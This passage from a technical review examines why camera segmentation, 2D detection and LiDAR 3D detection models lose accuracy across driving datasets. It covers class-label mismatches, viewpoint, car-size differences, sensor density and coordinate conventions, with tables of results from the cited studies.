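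Transfer to and from the Indian dataset, IDD, is worse. On IDD, a Cityscapes-trained network scores 34.8 points below the IDD-trained one, and a BDD100K-trained network scores 32.6 points below it. In the other direction, the IDD-trained network trails the locally trained one by 29.5 points on Cityscapes and 21.0 on BDD100K. Part of the gap comes from differences in the datasets' classes. Lambert and colleagues score each test dataset on all of its classes that appear in their combined list, and only IDD labels auto-rickshaws. A network trained elsewhere can't get that class right, even if it separates the vehicle well from its surroundings. The same problem is larger in the Mapillary Vistas column, because that dataset has dozens of classes that the others lack. Cityscapes and BDD100K share their 19 classes, so label differences affect the comparison between them least.

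Surprisingly, the network trained on COCO's everyday photographs scores 44.9 on BDD100K and 31.1 on IDD, slightly more than the network trained on German streets. COCO has 35 times as many images, so this does not prove that street scenes are a poor source of training data, but it suggests that a few thousand images from one country's streets give little advantage in another's.

The Mapillary-trained network comes closest to the local models, with gaps of 5.6 points on Cityscapes, 4.1 on BDD100K and 14.3 on IDD. Mapillary's photographs come from all over the world and from many cameras, but Mapillary also has more photographs than the other three driving datasets, so the grid doesn't show how much variety and quantity each contribute.

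### When the outsider beats the local model

Lambert and colleagues trained on the large, modern datasets and also tested on older, smaller ones that they had kept out of training. Three of these show road scenes: CamVid from the United Kingdom (101 images), KITTI (200) and WildDash (70). WildDash consists mainly of unusual and hazardous scenes from around the world, with bad weather, image noise and lens distortion, and has no training set of its own.

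| Trained on | CamVid | KITTI | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76.1 | 57.6 | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | 70.7 | 54.5 | 52.2 |
| IDD | 72.1 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 82.1 | 67.7 | 55.4 |
| COCO | 58.7 | 47.6 | 38.2 |
| All seven (MSeg) | 83.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| The test dataset itself (local model) | 78.8 | 58.4 | none |

On KITTI, the Mapillary-trained network scores 67.7 and the local model, trained on KITTI itself, scores 58.4. On CamVid, the Mapillary-trained network beats the local model by 3.3 points. Mapillary's images surely resemble the test streets no more than the local training images do, so the local models probably did worse because they had few labelled images to learn from.

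A weak local model can also make a poor transfer look perfect. The Cityscapes-trained network scores 57.6 on KITTI, less than a point below the local model, but the Mapillary-trained network scores 10 points higher on the same 200 images. The small gap to the local model is therefore not evidence that there is no domain shift between Cityscapes and KITTI, even though both datasets are German. Even on the larger datasets, the local model's score is not an upper limit, since the network trained on all seven datasets beats it by 2.9 points on Cityscapes and 5.1 on BDD100K.

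On WildDash, the networks trained on the four driving datasets rank in exactly the reverse order of their scores on their own datasets. The Cityscapes network has the highest score on its own dataset (77.5) and the lowest on WildDash (30.1), below even the network trained on COCO. The Mapillary network has the lowest score on its own dataset (53.0) and the highest on WildDash (55.4). The exact reversal may not hold in general, because the scores on the networks' own datasets depend on each dataset's class list and difficulty, and the WildDash test has only 70 images. But a high in-distribution score clearly did not predict which network would cope with bad conditions.

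In one WildDash image of a snowy street, the Mapillary-trained network labelled the road as sky, and the COCO-trained one labelled it as wall. Only the network trained on all seven datasets recognized the road. That network ranked first on WildDash's public leaderboard, whose organizers keep the labels hidden. It scored 48.3 on the leaderboard's combined measure, ahead of a competitor that had trained on WildDash images (46.9) and the best earlier entry that had not (39.0).

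### Boxes instead of pixels

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) published the most recent train-test grid for 2D detection in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained a separate Faster R-CNN on each of four datasets, using the same schedule: Cityscapes, BDD100K, COCO and Objects365 (a general photo collection with 365 classes). They call the two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, setting-specific because each covers one kind of scene from one kind of viewpoint, and they call the other two setting-agnostic.

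People can usually tell whether two images come from the same dataset. When Chakraborty and colleagues tested 78 participants on pairs of images, 84 percent of the answers were right.

The scores are mAP by the strict COCO convention, in points out of 100, calculated only over classes that appear in both the training and test datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K | Tested on COCO | Tested on Objects365 |
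|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 40.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| BDD100K | 27.5 | 29.8 | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| COCO | 20.6 | 13.1 | 37.6 | 4.6 |
| Objects365 | 26.8 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 19.8 |

This layout follows the heading of the original table, which puts the training datasets in the columns and the test datasets in the rows. Chakraborty and colleagues read the table the other way round in their discussion. They call Cityscapes the most transferable training set and say that a detector trained on Cityscapes scores 27.5 on BDD100K, while one trained on BDD100K scores 2.5 on Cityscapes.

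The heading is much more likely to be right. It fits the paper's abstract, which places the worst failures in transfers from specific datasets to general ones, although the conclusion reverses the direction again. It also fits the sample images, in which Chakraborty and colleagues find that a detector trained on Objects365 works well on Cityscapes. That pair scores 26.8 if the heading is right and 2.0 under the other reading.

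A detector trained on BDD100K scores only 2.3 points lower on Cityscapes than on BDD100K, but it scores 12.7 points lower there than a detector trained on Cityscapes. As in segmentation, the drop between datasets misses most of the loss relative to a model trained on the test dataset. In the other direction, the Cityscapes-trained detector scores 37.7 points lower on BDD100K than on Cityscapes, and 27.3 points lower than the detector trained on BDD100K.

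Part of the imbalance must come from the amount of training data. For detection, BDD100K has 70,000 labelled training images and Cityscapes has a few thousand, whereas the two datasets are much closer in size for segmentation. BDD100K also covers night, rain and snow, which Cityscapes lacks.

The 2.5-point loss is hard to accept as a measure of domain shift because it is only 8 percent of the local model's score. Sakaridis and colleagues' Cityscapes-trained Faster R-CNN lost 25 percent relative to the local score on Swiss roads in fog, darkness, rain and snow, and the Cityscapes-trained segmentation network lost 30 percent on BDD100K itself. The 2.5-point figure also comes from a single training run. It is reasonable evidence that models transfer better from a broad driving dataset to a narrow one than the reverse, but poor evidence of how much better.

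Detectors trained on general photographs do better on street scenes than detectors trained on street scenes do on general photographs. Those trained on COCO and Objects365 score 20.6 and 26.8 on Cityscapes, while neither driving dataset produces a detector that reaches 2 points on COCO. Findings in *The Missing Link* (Uijlings, 2022) may help explain why. Individual cars look much alike in COCO and BDD100K, and both datasets have rear views, side views and cars partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. The scenes differ, because every BDD100K image is taken from behind a windscreen, whereas COCO also has cars beside sports fields. COCO includes scenes similar to the driver's view, along with others that BDD100K lacks.

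### How much of the loss is a matter of labels?

A model can identify an object correctly and still be marked wrong because the test dataset defines its classes differently. Lambert and colleagues had to reconcile such differences before they could combine their seven datasets. Pooling the class lists and merging only classes with synonymous names gave 316 classes with many contradictions. COCO and ADE20K have a single class for a person, while Mapillary Vistas has four: pedestrians, bicyclists, motorcyclists and other riders. Mapillary Vistas also has separate classes for potholes, bike lanes, crosswalks and lane markings, all of which count as road elsewhere. A network trained on the pooled data therefore gets conflicting labels for the same kind of road surface, depending on which dataset the image came from.

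Lambert and colleagues reduced the list to 194 classes. Where one dataset's class was broader than another's, they either merged the finer classes or paid annotators to sort the broad class's objects into the finer ones. At test time, they add up the network's probabilities for the finer classes to get the probability of the coarser label. For example, the probability of "rider" in Cityscapes is the sum of the probabilities for bicyclists, motorcyclists and other riders.

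They then compared three versions of the combined training set:

| Training set | CamVid | KITTI | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classes, matched to the test by name | 56.3 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| Unified classes, without relabelled objects | 82.0 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Unified classes, with relabelled objects | 83.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |

With the same images and the same network, using a unified list of classes instead of naively merging the training datasets' labels raised the score by 25.7 points on CamVid, 6.8 on WildDash and 3.9 on KITTI. Some of that gain comes only from how predictions are scored, because the naive version's lane-marking predictions count as errors wherever the test dataset labels those pixels as road. Relabelling 221,323 objects, which took the annotators 1.34 years of combined work, added no more than 1.5 points on road scenes and may have slightly lowered the score on WildDash.

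The choice of classes can change which of two models scores higher. In the 2020 Robust Vision Challenge, where one model had to handle seven datasets, the winning entry, SwiftNet, scored 40.4 on Mapillary Vistas and the MSeg network scored 34.2. MSeg had merged 19 of the 65 classes in that test, so it got zero for each of them. Without those classes, MSeg scored 48.3 and SwiftNet 43.5.

The choice of classes to average can also change which dataset looks hardest. *Evaluation of Detection and Segmentation Tasks on Driving Datasets*, by Singh, Rahane and colleagues, reports scores for Faster R-CNN detectors that were each trained and tested on the same dataset. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, they average 49.6 on Cityscapes, 54.3 on BDD100K and 42.2 on IDD, an Indian dataset. The IDD average covers 15 classes, including caravans, trailers and trains, which have few examples in the dataset and on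 which the detector scored zero. Eight classes have scores for all three datasets. IDD is the easiest over seven of them (people, riders, cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and bicycles), with an average of 64.9 against 50.8 for Cityscapes and 58.4 for BDD100K. It is still the easiest when the eighth, trains, is included, at 56.8 against 49.6 for Cityscapes and 51.1 for BDD100K, where the detector also scored zero on trains. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the differences between datasets to geographic domain shift, but a detector tested on the dataset it was trained on doesn't face any.

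Chakraborty and colleagues tried to measure the effect of class names in detection by scoring every transfer twice. Closed-label scoring, used in their grid above, discards any prediction whose class is not in both datasets. Open-label scoring instead renames each predicted class to the most similar class in the test dataset, if their similarity is at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. They measure the similarity between class names with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions that can also compare two pieces of text. The boxes stay where they were, so the difference between the two scores isolates the effect of naming.

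Every transfer improved, but only by 1.2 to 3.6 points. The BDD100K-trained detector rose from 27.5 to 28.7 on Cityscapes, closing about a tenth of its gap to the local model. The COCO-trained detector rose from 13.1 to 16.0 on BDD100K, where the local model scores 29.8. So different names account for only a small part of the loss in this grid. In a separate analysis, Chakraborty and colleagues report far larger gains for Objects365-trained detectors, up to 25 points on BDD100K, compared with 2.9 in the main results. These larger gains are probably errors, because one of that analysis's tables gives that pair a starting score of 29.8, which is the BDD100K-trained detector's score on BDD100K in the grid.

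Renaming classes can't resolve every difference in how datasets are annotated. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) illustrates such differences among Cityscapes, Waymo's dataset and nuImages, a set of labelled camera images from the makers of nuScenes. Besides their classes, datasets can differ in how tightly boxes fit and which objects are left unlabelled as background. A transferred detector is penalized for finding an object that the new dataset leaves unlabelled. The paper proposes converting one dataset's labels to the other's conventions before training, which improved AP by up to 4.8 points over competing methods. This suggests that differences in annotation style reduce accuracy at least as much as differences in class names, though the gain was measured in training on combined datasets, not in zero-shot transfer.

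### From the windscreen to the lamp post

Changing the dataset often changes the viewpoint too. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually direct test of this. It uses 45,986 images from 3,679 traffic cameras in Bengaluru, where part of IDD was also recorded, so the vehicles and traffic are much the same in both datasets. IDD was recorded from a car, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that dashboard cameras sit one to two metres above the road. The traffic cameras look down from poles at four to eight metres, so vehicles appear smaller, show their roofs and hide each other in different ways.

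Sharma and colleagues took detectors pretrained on COCO, fine-tuned each on one of two datasets, and tested each on both, using only the vehicle classes the datasets share. The scores are mAP under the strict convention.

| Detector | IDD-trained, on IDD | IDD-trained, on BMD-45 | BMD-45-trained, on BMD-45 | BMD-45-trained, on IDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-FINE X | 44.4 | 46.8 | 82.3 | 26.1 |
| YOLOv12-S | 35.8 | 17.4 | 61.3 | 14.1 |

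On the traffic cameras, the IDD-trained D-FINE scores 35.5 points below a D-FINE trained on those cameras, which scores 82.3. This gap is visible only by comparison with the local model, because the IDD-trained model scores 2.4 points higher on the traffic cameras than on IDD. In the other direction, the D-FINE trained on the traffic cameras drops 56.2 points when tested on IDD, where it scores 18.3 points below the IDD-trained model.

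The gap between D-FINE and YOLOv12-S grows from 8.6 points on IDD to 29.4 points on BMD-45, so the choice of detector mattered much more after the change of viewpoint.

Several factors besides viewpoint contribute to these gaps. Sharma and colleagues removed the largest labelling conflict by excluding bicycles and motorcycles, whose boxes include the rider in BMD-45 but usually not in IDD. The remaining boxes still differ, because those in IDD are drawn around segmentation outlines, whereas volunteers made those in BMD-45 by correcting the output of another detector, RT-DETRv2. A detector trained on BMD-45 can learn to draw boxes the way RT-DETRv2 does, which would raise its score on BMD-45.

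On about 3,000 expert-labelled images, the best IDD-trained detector scored 46, close to its score on the volunteers' labels. The best detector trained on expert labels scored 70.3 on a held-out part of the same collection, well below the headline score of 82.3. The two expert-label scores differ by about 24 points, compared with 35 for the headline scores. The comparison is rough because the test images and possibly the classes differ, but it suggests that viewpoint has a smaller effect than the headline gap implies.

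A dataset that matches the target in country and viewpoint can still yield less accurate detectors than a more varied dataset with a different viewpoint. Sharma and colleagues also trained detectors on TrafficCAM, a set of about 4,300 images from Indian traffic cameras, which has the right country and camera height. The best of them scored 39 on the expert-labelled images, 7 points less than the best detector trained on IDD's images, which were taken from the road. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to TrafficCAM's small size and small number of distinct camera positions. When they plotted the images by visual similarity, TrafficCAM fell into fewer than ten tight clusters.

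### The trouble with a favourite pair

Most research on domain shift in detection uses a few standard pairs of datasets and reports one number for each. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that this has made progress look more general than it is. The source is typically a set of computer-generated street scenes such as SIM10K, often with cars as the only class, and the target is Cityscapes. The two differ mainly in appearance, because rendered images have unrealistic textures and lighting. Methods that make the features from the two datasets statistically similar can fix much of this difference.

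Two real datasets also differ in class proportions, object sizes and street layout. Making their features alike does not address these differences, and Deshmukh and colleagues warn that it can blur distinctions the detector needs. They say that the field has "overfit to synthetic-to-real" and that the gains often fail to carry over to pairs of real datasets. This claim comes from a reading of the published literature, not a new experiment.

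The measurements above give the criticism some support. Across the twelve possible transfers between Cityscapes, BDD100K, IDD and Mapillary Vistas in Lambert and colleagues' grid, the drop ranges from minus 18.9 to 55.4 points, and the gap to the local model from 4.1 to 34.8. A study of a single pair could land anywhere in those ranges, and its result alone would not show where. Deployment is also likely to involve many rare targets rather than a single well-photographed one, and a method that needs many target images is of little use for rare targets. Yet only three of the roughly sixty methods that Deshmukh and colleagues classify are meant to work without any data from the target.

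Their other complaint is about mAP, which mixes different failures. A detector such as Faster R-CNN works in stages, and they write its output on a target image as

P_T(y | x) = ∫ P_T(y | b, x) P_T(b | x) db

Here x is the image, b is the candidate regions that the first stage proposes, and y is the final boxes and classes. The factor P_T(b | x) describes which regions the detector proposes in the target domain, and P_T(y | b, x) describes the boxes and classes that the later stages produce from them. If the first stage proposes no region around a pedestrian, the later stages cannot detect that pedestrian, even if they are improved.

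Deshmukh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting four measures alongside mAP: the share of objects that get at least one good proposal, classification accuracy when the true boxes are supplied, the position error of correct detections, and calibration (whether predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time).

Neither Chakraborty's nor Sharma's group reports these measures, but Sharma's group provides partial evidence by giving scores at a looser matching threshold. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the IDD-trained D-FINE scores 59.5 on the traffic cameras, compared with 46.8 under the strict rule. That is still 22.8 points below the local model's score under the strict rule, so most of the loss comes from missed, misclassified or falsely detected vehicles, and less from slightly misplaced boxes.

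## Why do LiDAR detectors trained in one country fail in another?

In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained the same LiDAR detector separately on five datasets and tested each copy on all five. The detector lost most of its accuracy when moved between Germany and the United States, even though a LiDAR, unlike a camera, measures distance directly and barely depends on daylight. The datasets were KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo's dataset, Argoverse (recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft Level 5 (recorded in Palo Alto).

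The detector, PointRCNN, works directly on the 3D points. The scores below are 3D AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7, in the easy setting, which covers unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
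| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The KITTI-trained detector scores 82.5 on KITTI and 11.9 on Waymo's data, a drop of 70.6 points. A detector trained on Waymo's data scores 85.3 there. The paper's text gives 11.9 and 85.3 as results for the moderate setting, but its table lists them under the easy setting. The moderate scores, which include cars up to 70 metres away, are 12.3 and 67.9.

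The reverse transfer is about as bad, as the Waymo-trained detector scores 13.1 on KITTI. Transfers between the Waymo and Lyft datasets, both recorded in the United States, go much better. The Waymo-trained detector falls 12.8 points short of the local model on Lyft, and the Lyft-trained detector falls 20.6 points short on Waymo. KITTI was also the smallest training set, with 3,712 scans against 11,000 to 13,000 for each of the others. That may have hurt the KITTI-trained detector abroad, but it can't explain why detectors trained on American data do so badly on KITTI.

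### Cars found but badly measured

The KITTI-trained detector scores 45.2 on Waymo's data in bird's-eye view, compared with 11.9 in 3D, which suggests that many of its boxes are in roughly the right place.

To check this, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI and lowered the IoU threshold step by step. The scores of detectors trained on other datasets rose immediately and levelled off below a threshold of about 0.4, where they roughly matched the KITTI-trained detector's. If these detectors had missed the cars altogether, they would have scored lower than the KITTI-trained one at every threshold. So they find the cars, and the loss comes from boxes that fit badly.

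A predicted box can fit badly because its centre, heading or size is wrong. To isolate the effect of size, Wang and colleagues took every predicted box that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2 and gave it that car's true length, width and height, while keeping the box's predicted heading and base centre. This requires ground-truth labels, so it can diagnose the problem but not fix it. They applied the same correction to the local models, which makes the comparison fair.

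| Transfer | As predicted | With true box sizes | Local model | Local model with true box sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 78.2 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 21.6 | 30.0 | 38.1 | 46.4 |

When a detector trained on KITTI is tested on Waymo, using cars' true sizes adds 65.2 points and shrinks the gap to a model trained on Waymo from 73.4 points to 9.1. In the other direction, the gap shrinks from 69.4 points to 6.4. Car size therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss on nearby cars between these two datasets.

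Some arithmetic shows why the threshold punishes size so hard. The average car box measures 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 metres in Waymo's data. Suppose a detector finds an average Waymo car, places its box exactly right, and gives it the average KITTI size. The smaller box lies wholly inside the larger one, so the IoU is the ratio of their volumes:

IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) ÷ (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 9.64 ÷ 18.13 = 0.53

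The box is 19 percent too small in length, 23 percent in width and 15 percent in height, so it fails the 0.7 IoU threshold in 3D. In the bird's-eye view its IoU is 0.62, which is closer but still too low. Real cars vary in size around the average, so some still match.

A LiDAR detector can't measure a car's full size directly from the points, because the laser hits only the sides that face the sensor. Wang and colleagues argue that the network has to infer the rest from the cars it was trained on, and in their tests the predicted sizes stayed close to those in the training data even where the actual cars were smaller.

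A later experiment in *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) fits this arithmetic well. It transferred a different detector, CenterPoint, among KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo's dataset and ONCE, a Chinese dataset recorded with a 40-beam LiDAR. By the paper's measurements, a perfectly placed box of average ONCE size has an IoU of 0.74 with an average KITTI car, compared with 0.60 for nuScenes and 0.57 for Waymo. On small vehicles in KITTI, the ONCE-trained detector scored 55.5, the nuScenes-trained one 7.8 and the Waymo-trained one 11.6, against 68.2 for a detector trained on KITTI. ONCE has a sparser sensor than KITTI or Waymo and was recorded on another continent, but its cars are close enough in size to German ones for the boxes to meet the IoU threshold.

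### Correcting the size

If the average car size in the new place is known, the training data can be altered to match it. Wang and colleagues call this statistical normalization. They first compute the difference between the mean sizes in the target and source datasets:

Δ = (Δh, Δw, Δl) = (h, w, l) of the average target car − (h, w, l) of the average source car

The average car in Waymo is 0.26 metres taller, 0.49 metres wider and 0.91 metres longer than in KITTI. One method adds the difference in average size between the source and target datasets to the box of every labelled car in the source, stretches or shrinks the LiDAR points inside to fit, and puts them back into the scene. The existing detector is then trained further on the altered scenes. The method uses no labelled scenes from the target, only its average car height, width and length.

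They compared it with two alternatives. The first leaves the detector unchanged and adds Δ to the size of every box it outputs. The second trains the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the target, with scores averaged over five repetitions.

| Transfer | No correction | Δ added to the output | Statistical normalization | Ten labelled scenes | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
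| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| KITTI → Lyft | 51.8 | 23.5 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 3.9 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |

Statistical normalization adds 41.4 points when a detector trained on KITTI is tested on Waymo, but a 32-point gap remains. Adding the difference in average car size (Δ) to the detector's output instead usually makes results worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the predicted boxes already shift a little towards the new sizes, because the LiDAR points on a larger car spread wider, so adding the full difference overshoots.

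Adding Δ seems to overshoot mainly in height. In all four transfers from KITTI, it raised the bird's-eye score (from 45.2 to 86.1 on Waymo, for example), but the 3D score stayed low or collapsed. The boxes therefore had roughly the right footprint but the wrong height. Perhaps the detector already measured height fairly well without Δ, since LiDAR points often land on both the roof and the ground beside a car.

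Fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes from the target dataset works at least as well as statistical normalization for every dataset except nuScenes. On KITTI, detectors pretrained on Lyft or Waymo data and fine-tuned on 20 labelled scenes matched a detector trained from scratch on 500. Besides object sizes, labelled scenes reflect the target dataset's labelling rules and point patterns, so this result doesn't separate the effect of size from other causes.

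Wang and colleagues also calculated the three averages from German and US car sales figures instead of the dataset itself, and describe the results as slightly worse. That is fair for Lyft, where the score fell from 73.3 to 69.9, but on Waymo's data it fell from 53.3 to 22.8, so most of the gain was lost.

Width is the likely cause. Cars sold in the United States were on average 14 centimetres wider than those sold in Germany, but Waymo's boxes are 49 centimetres wider than KITTI's. Waymo's average box is also 35 centimetres shorter but 18 centimetres wider than the average car sold in the United States, which vehicle styles alone don't explain well. Part of the reason could be whether annotators end a box at the doors or at the wing mirrors, though Wang and colleagues report that most boxes fit tightly around the LiDAR points. Some of the difference that the paper attributes to car size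 may therefore come from labelling.

Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, found another sign that width matters most. Many detectors start from an anchor, a preset box size, and output each dimension as a multiple of it. A detector trained on Waymo's data with an anchor 1.6 metres wide must multiply that width by about 1.3 to reach the Waymo average of 2.11 metres, and it will tend to apply the same multiplier to German cars. When Eskandar and colleagues changed only the anchor at test time, without retraining, the car score of a detector called SECOND rose from 16.4 to 66.8 from Waymo to KITTI.

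In the search for the best anchor, shortening the anchor from 3.9 to 3.6 metres raised the score from 11.1 to 24.6, and then narrowing it from 1.6 to 1.3 metres raised the score to 65.0. The search used the same KITTI data for tuning and testing, so the result overstates the score a developer could get in a new place. It does show that the network had already learned enough to find German cars.

Randomly enlarging and shrinking the cars during training can also handle size differences, without any size figures from the target dataset. *ST3D* (2021) reports that this alone raised 3D AP on KITTI from 27.5 to 54.7 for a detector trained on Waymo. When Eskandar and colleagues tried it with SECOND, the score rose by 25.5 points on KITTI but fell by 8.4 on Waymo's own data and by 4.6 on nuScenes, where cars are about as large as in Waymo's.

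### When the sensor matters more than the cars

Wang and colleagues conclude that car size explains most of the accuracy loss across datasets. Their results support this for transfers to and from KITTI, but not for all pairs. From Waymo to nuScenes, replacing the predicted sizes with the true ones only narrows the gap to a model trained on nuScenes from 16.5 points to 16.4.

Differences between LiDAR sensors are an obvious possible cause. nuScenes has one 32-beam LiDAR, and Wang and colleagues counted about ten times as many points per car in Waymo's data. *Domain Generalization of 3D Object Detection by Density-Resampling* (Li, Ma and Li, 2023) compares a remedy for differences in object size with a remedy for differences in point density, both on the Voxel R-CNN detector and scored by 3D AP for cars. The paper's own method randomly deletes LiDAR beams or interpolates new ones during training.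 It also trains the network to restore thinned-out scenes, which allows small updates at test time.

| Transfer | No correction | Statistical normalization | Density resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 19.3 | 49.3 | 20.2 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 19.0 | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 19.1 | 18.8 | 22.3 |

Between the two 64-beam datasets, correcting density gains one point and correcting size gains 30. From Waymo to nuScenes, correcting density helps more than correcting size, but neither helps much. *ST3D++* (2021) also found that statistical normalization helped little, or did harm, from Waymo to nuScenes and to Lyft.

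Two real datasets always differ in several ways, so Eskandar and colleagues isolated the effect of beam count by thinning KITTI's 64-beam scans to 32 and 16 beams. This leaves the streets, cars and labels unchanged. The table gives 3D AP for PV-RCNN, a detector that combines a grid with individual points. The random thinning column gives results for the same detector trained with half or three quarters of the beams removed from some scans.

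| Class and test beams | Trained on 64 beams | Trained with random thinning | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 32 | 77.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| Cars, 16 | 54.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Pedestrians, 32 | 54.0 | 61.3 | 51.8 |
| Pedestrians, 16 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Cyclists, 32 | 50.3 | 64.2 | 61.6 |
| Cyclists, 16 | 26.4 | 46.3 | 49.8 |

Halving the number of LiDAR beams creates a gap of only 4 points for cars, but with a quarter of the beams the gap is about 19 points for cars, 26 for pedestrians and 23 for cyclists. Randomly thinning the training scans closes almost all of the gap, but here the thinned scans perfectly match the test scans. When a detector trained on Waymo was tested on nuScenes, the same method raised its car score from 20.4 to 24.0, about a fifth of the way to the 37.9 reached by a model trained on nuScenes.

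LiDAR sensors differ in vertical coverage as well as beam count. Waymo's main LiDAR covers angles from 17.6 degrees below the horizon to 2.4 above, and the nuScenes LiDAR covers 30 below to 10 above, so their beams strike a car at different heights and spacings. Eskandar and colleagues regard the difference in coverage as the hardest to overcome.

Detectors transfer far more easily from a sparse sensor to a dense one. Those trained on 16-beam scans scored higher on 64-beam scans than on 16-beam ones, and most came close to the local model. In the 2020 grid, the nuScenes-trained detector had a bird's-eye score of 73.4 on nuScenes data and 89.0 on Lyft's. *ST3D* likewise concludes that the density of the target data matters more than that of the source data.

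A LiDAR sensor with more beams does not always put more points on an object. Soum-Fontez and colleagues found an average of 424 points on a car in ONCE and 253 in KITTI, even though KITTI's sensor has more beams. They attribute the difference to ONCE's cars being closer to the sensor, on narrow streets in dense Chinese cities.

Distance also thins out the LiDAR points, and it widens the accuracy gap even after correcting for object size. With true box sizes, the KITTI-trained PointRCNN's score on Waymo's data trails the local model's by 9 points within 30 metres, 11 between 30 and 50 metres, and 14 beyond 50 metres. The 14-point gap is nearly a third of the local model's score.

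### Coordinates and units

Some of the loss comes from how datasets record LiDAR points, rather than from differences in streets or cars. Each point has coordinates measured from an origin, usually the sensor or the ground beneath it, and an intensity, which is the strength of the reflection. Datasets put the origin in different places, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues note that each uses its own proprietary formula to convert physical intensity into a number.

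*MUSDA* (2026) measured how these conventions affect a detector that uses both LiDAR and cameras, trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo. At a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, the car score was 25.8 with no correction, 34.2 after aligning the coordinates, and 44.0 after also discarding intensity. For pedestrians, at a threshold of 0.3, the same steps lowered the score from 17.3 to 12.2. Since correcting for these conventions alone raised the car score by 18 points, an uncorrected score can badly exaggerate domain shift, and many studies align the heights beforehand for this reason.

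Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, go further and argue that detectors rely too much on absolute position altogether. They replace each point's coordinates with a description of its small neighbourhood. For N points p₁ to p_N with mean μ, the main part of the description is the covariance matrix:

Σ = (1/N) × the sum over all i of (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

If the whole neighbourhood moves, μ moves with it and Σ stays the same, so the input contains the local shape of a surface but not its location. The network still gets the location of things from their place in its grid.

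Without any information about target car sizes, this method raised mAP over cars, pedestrians and cyclists by more than 21 points from Waymo to KITTI and more than 12 from nuScenes to KITTI, compared with the best earlier method for unseen targets. Car size is evidently not the only reason Waymo detectors fail on KITTI, although an average over three classes doesn't show how much of the gain came from better-sized car boxes. The gain from Waymo to nuScenes was small, which Malić and colleagues attribute to the change from a dense sensor to a sparse one. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), a segmentation paper, merges the five latest nuScenes scans to get a denser cloud.

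### Pedestrians, cyclists and class definitions

Pedestrians can help test the size explanation because they vary much less in size than cars. The average pedestrian box is between 1.75 and 1.84 metres high in all five datasets that Wang and colleagues used. If size differences cause the loss of accuracy from Waymo to KITTI, pedestrian detection should lose little.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues' CenterPoint detector, trained on Waymo, scored 11.6 on KITTI's small vehicles, while a model trained on KITTI scored 68.2. But the Waymo-trained model scored higher on pedestrians, 47.4 to 31.5, and slightly higher on two-wheelers, 43.6 to 42.4. The change of sensor, country and scenery was the same for all three classes. The KITTI-trained model is weak on pedestrians because KITTI has only 0.6 per scan, compared with 13.5 in Waymo's data.

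Detectors lose more accuracy on pedestrians than on cars when the new data is sparser than the training data. A pedestrian has an average of 12 LiDAR points in nuScenes and 91 in Waymo's data. Eskandar and colleagues tested a Waymo-trained PV-RCNN on nuScenes, where its AP for pedestrians was 5.8, about a quarter of the 24.6 of a model trained on nuScenes. On cars, the Waymo-trained model kept more than half of the nuScenes-trained model's score.

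Differences in class definitions also cause errors. Waymo has a single vehicle class that includes trucks and buses, so a Waymo-trained detector falsely detects cars in datasets that label trucks separately. Argoverse labels Ford's F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. ONCE draws a cyclist's box around the bicycle alone and KITTI includes the rider, so the average box is 1.3 metres high in ONCE and 1.7 in KITTI. An average ONCE box placed perfectly on an average KITTI cyclist has an IoU of about 0.54, just above the threshold of 0.5. Yet the ONCE-trained detector scored 40.1 on KITTI's two-wheelers, close to the 42.4 of a detector trained on KITTI, so the mismatch had little effect in this case.

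### Rain in Kirkland

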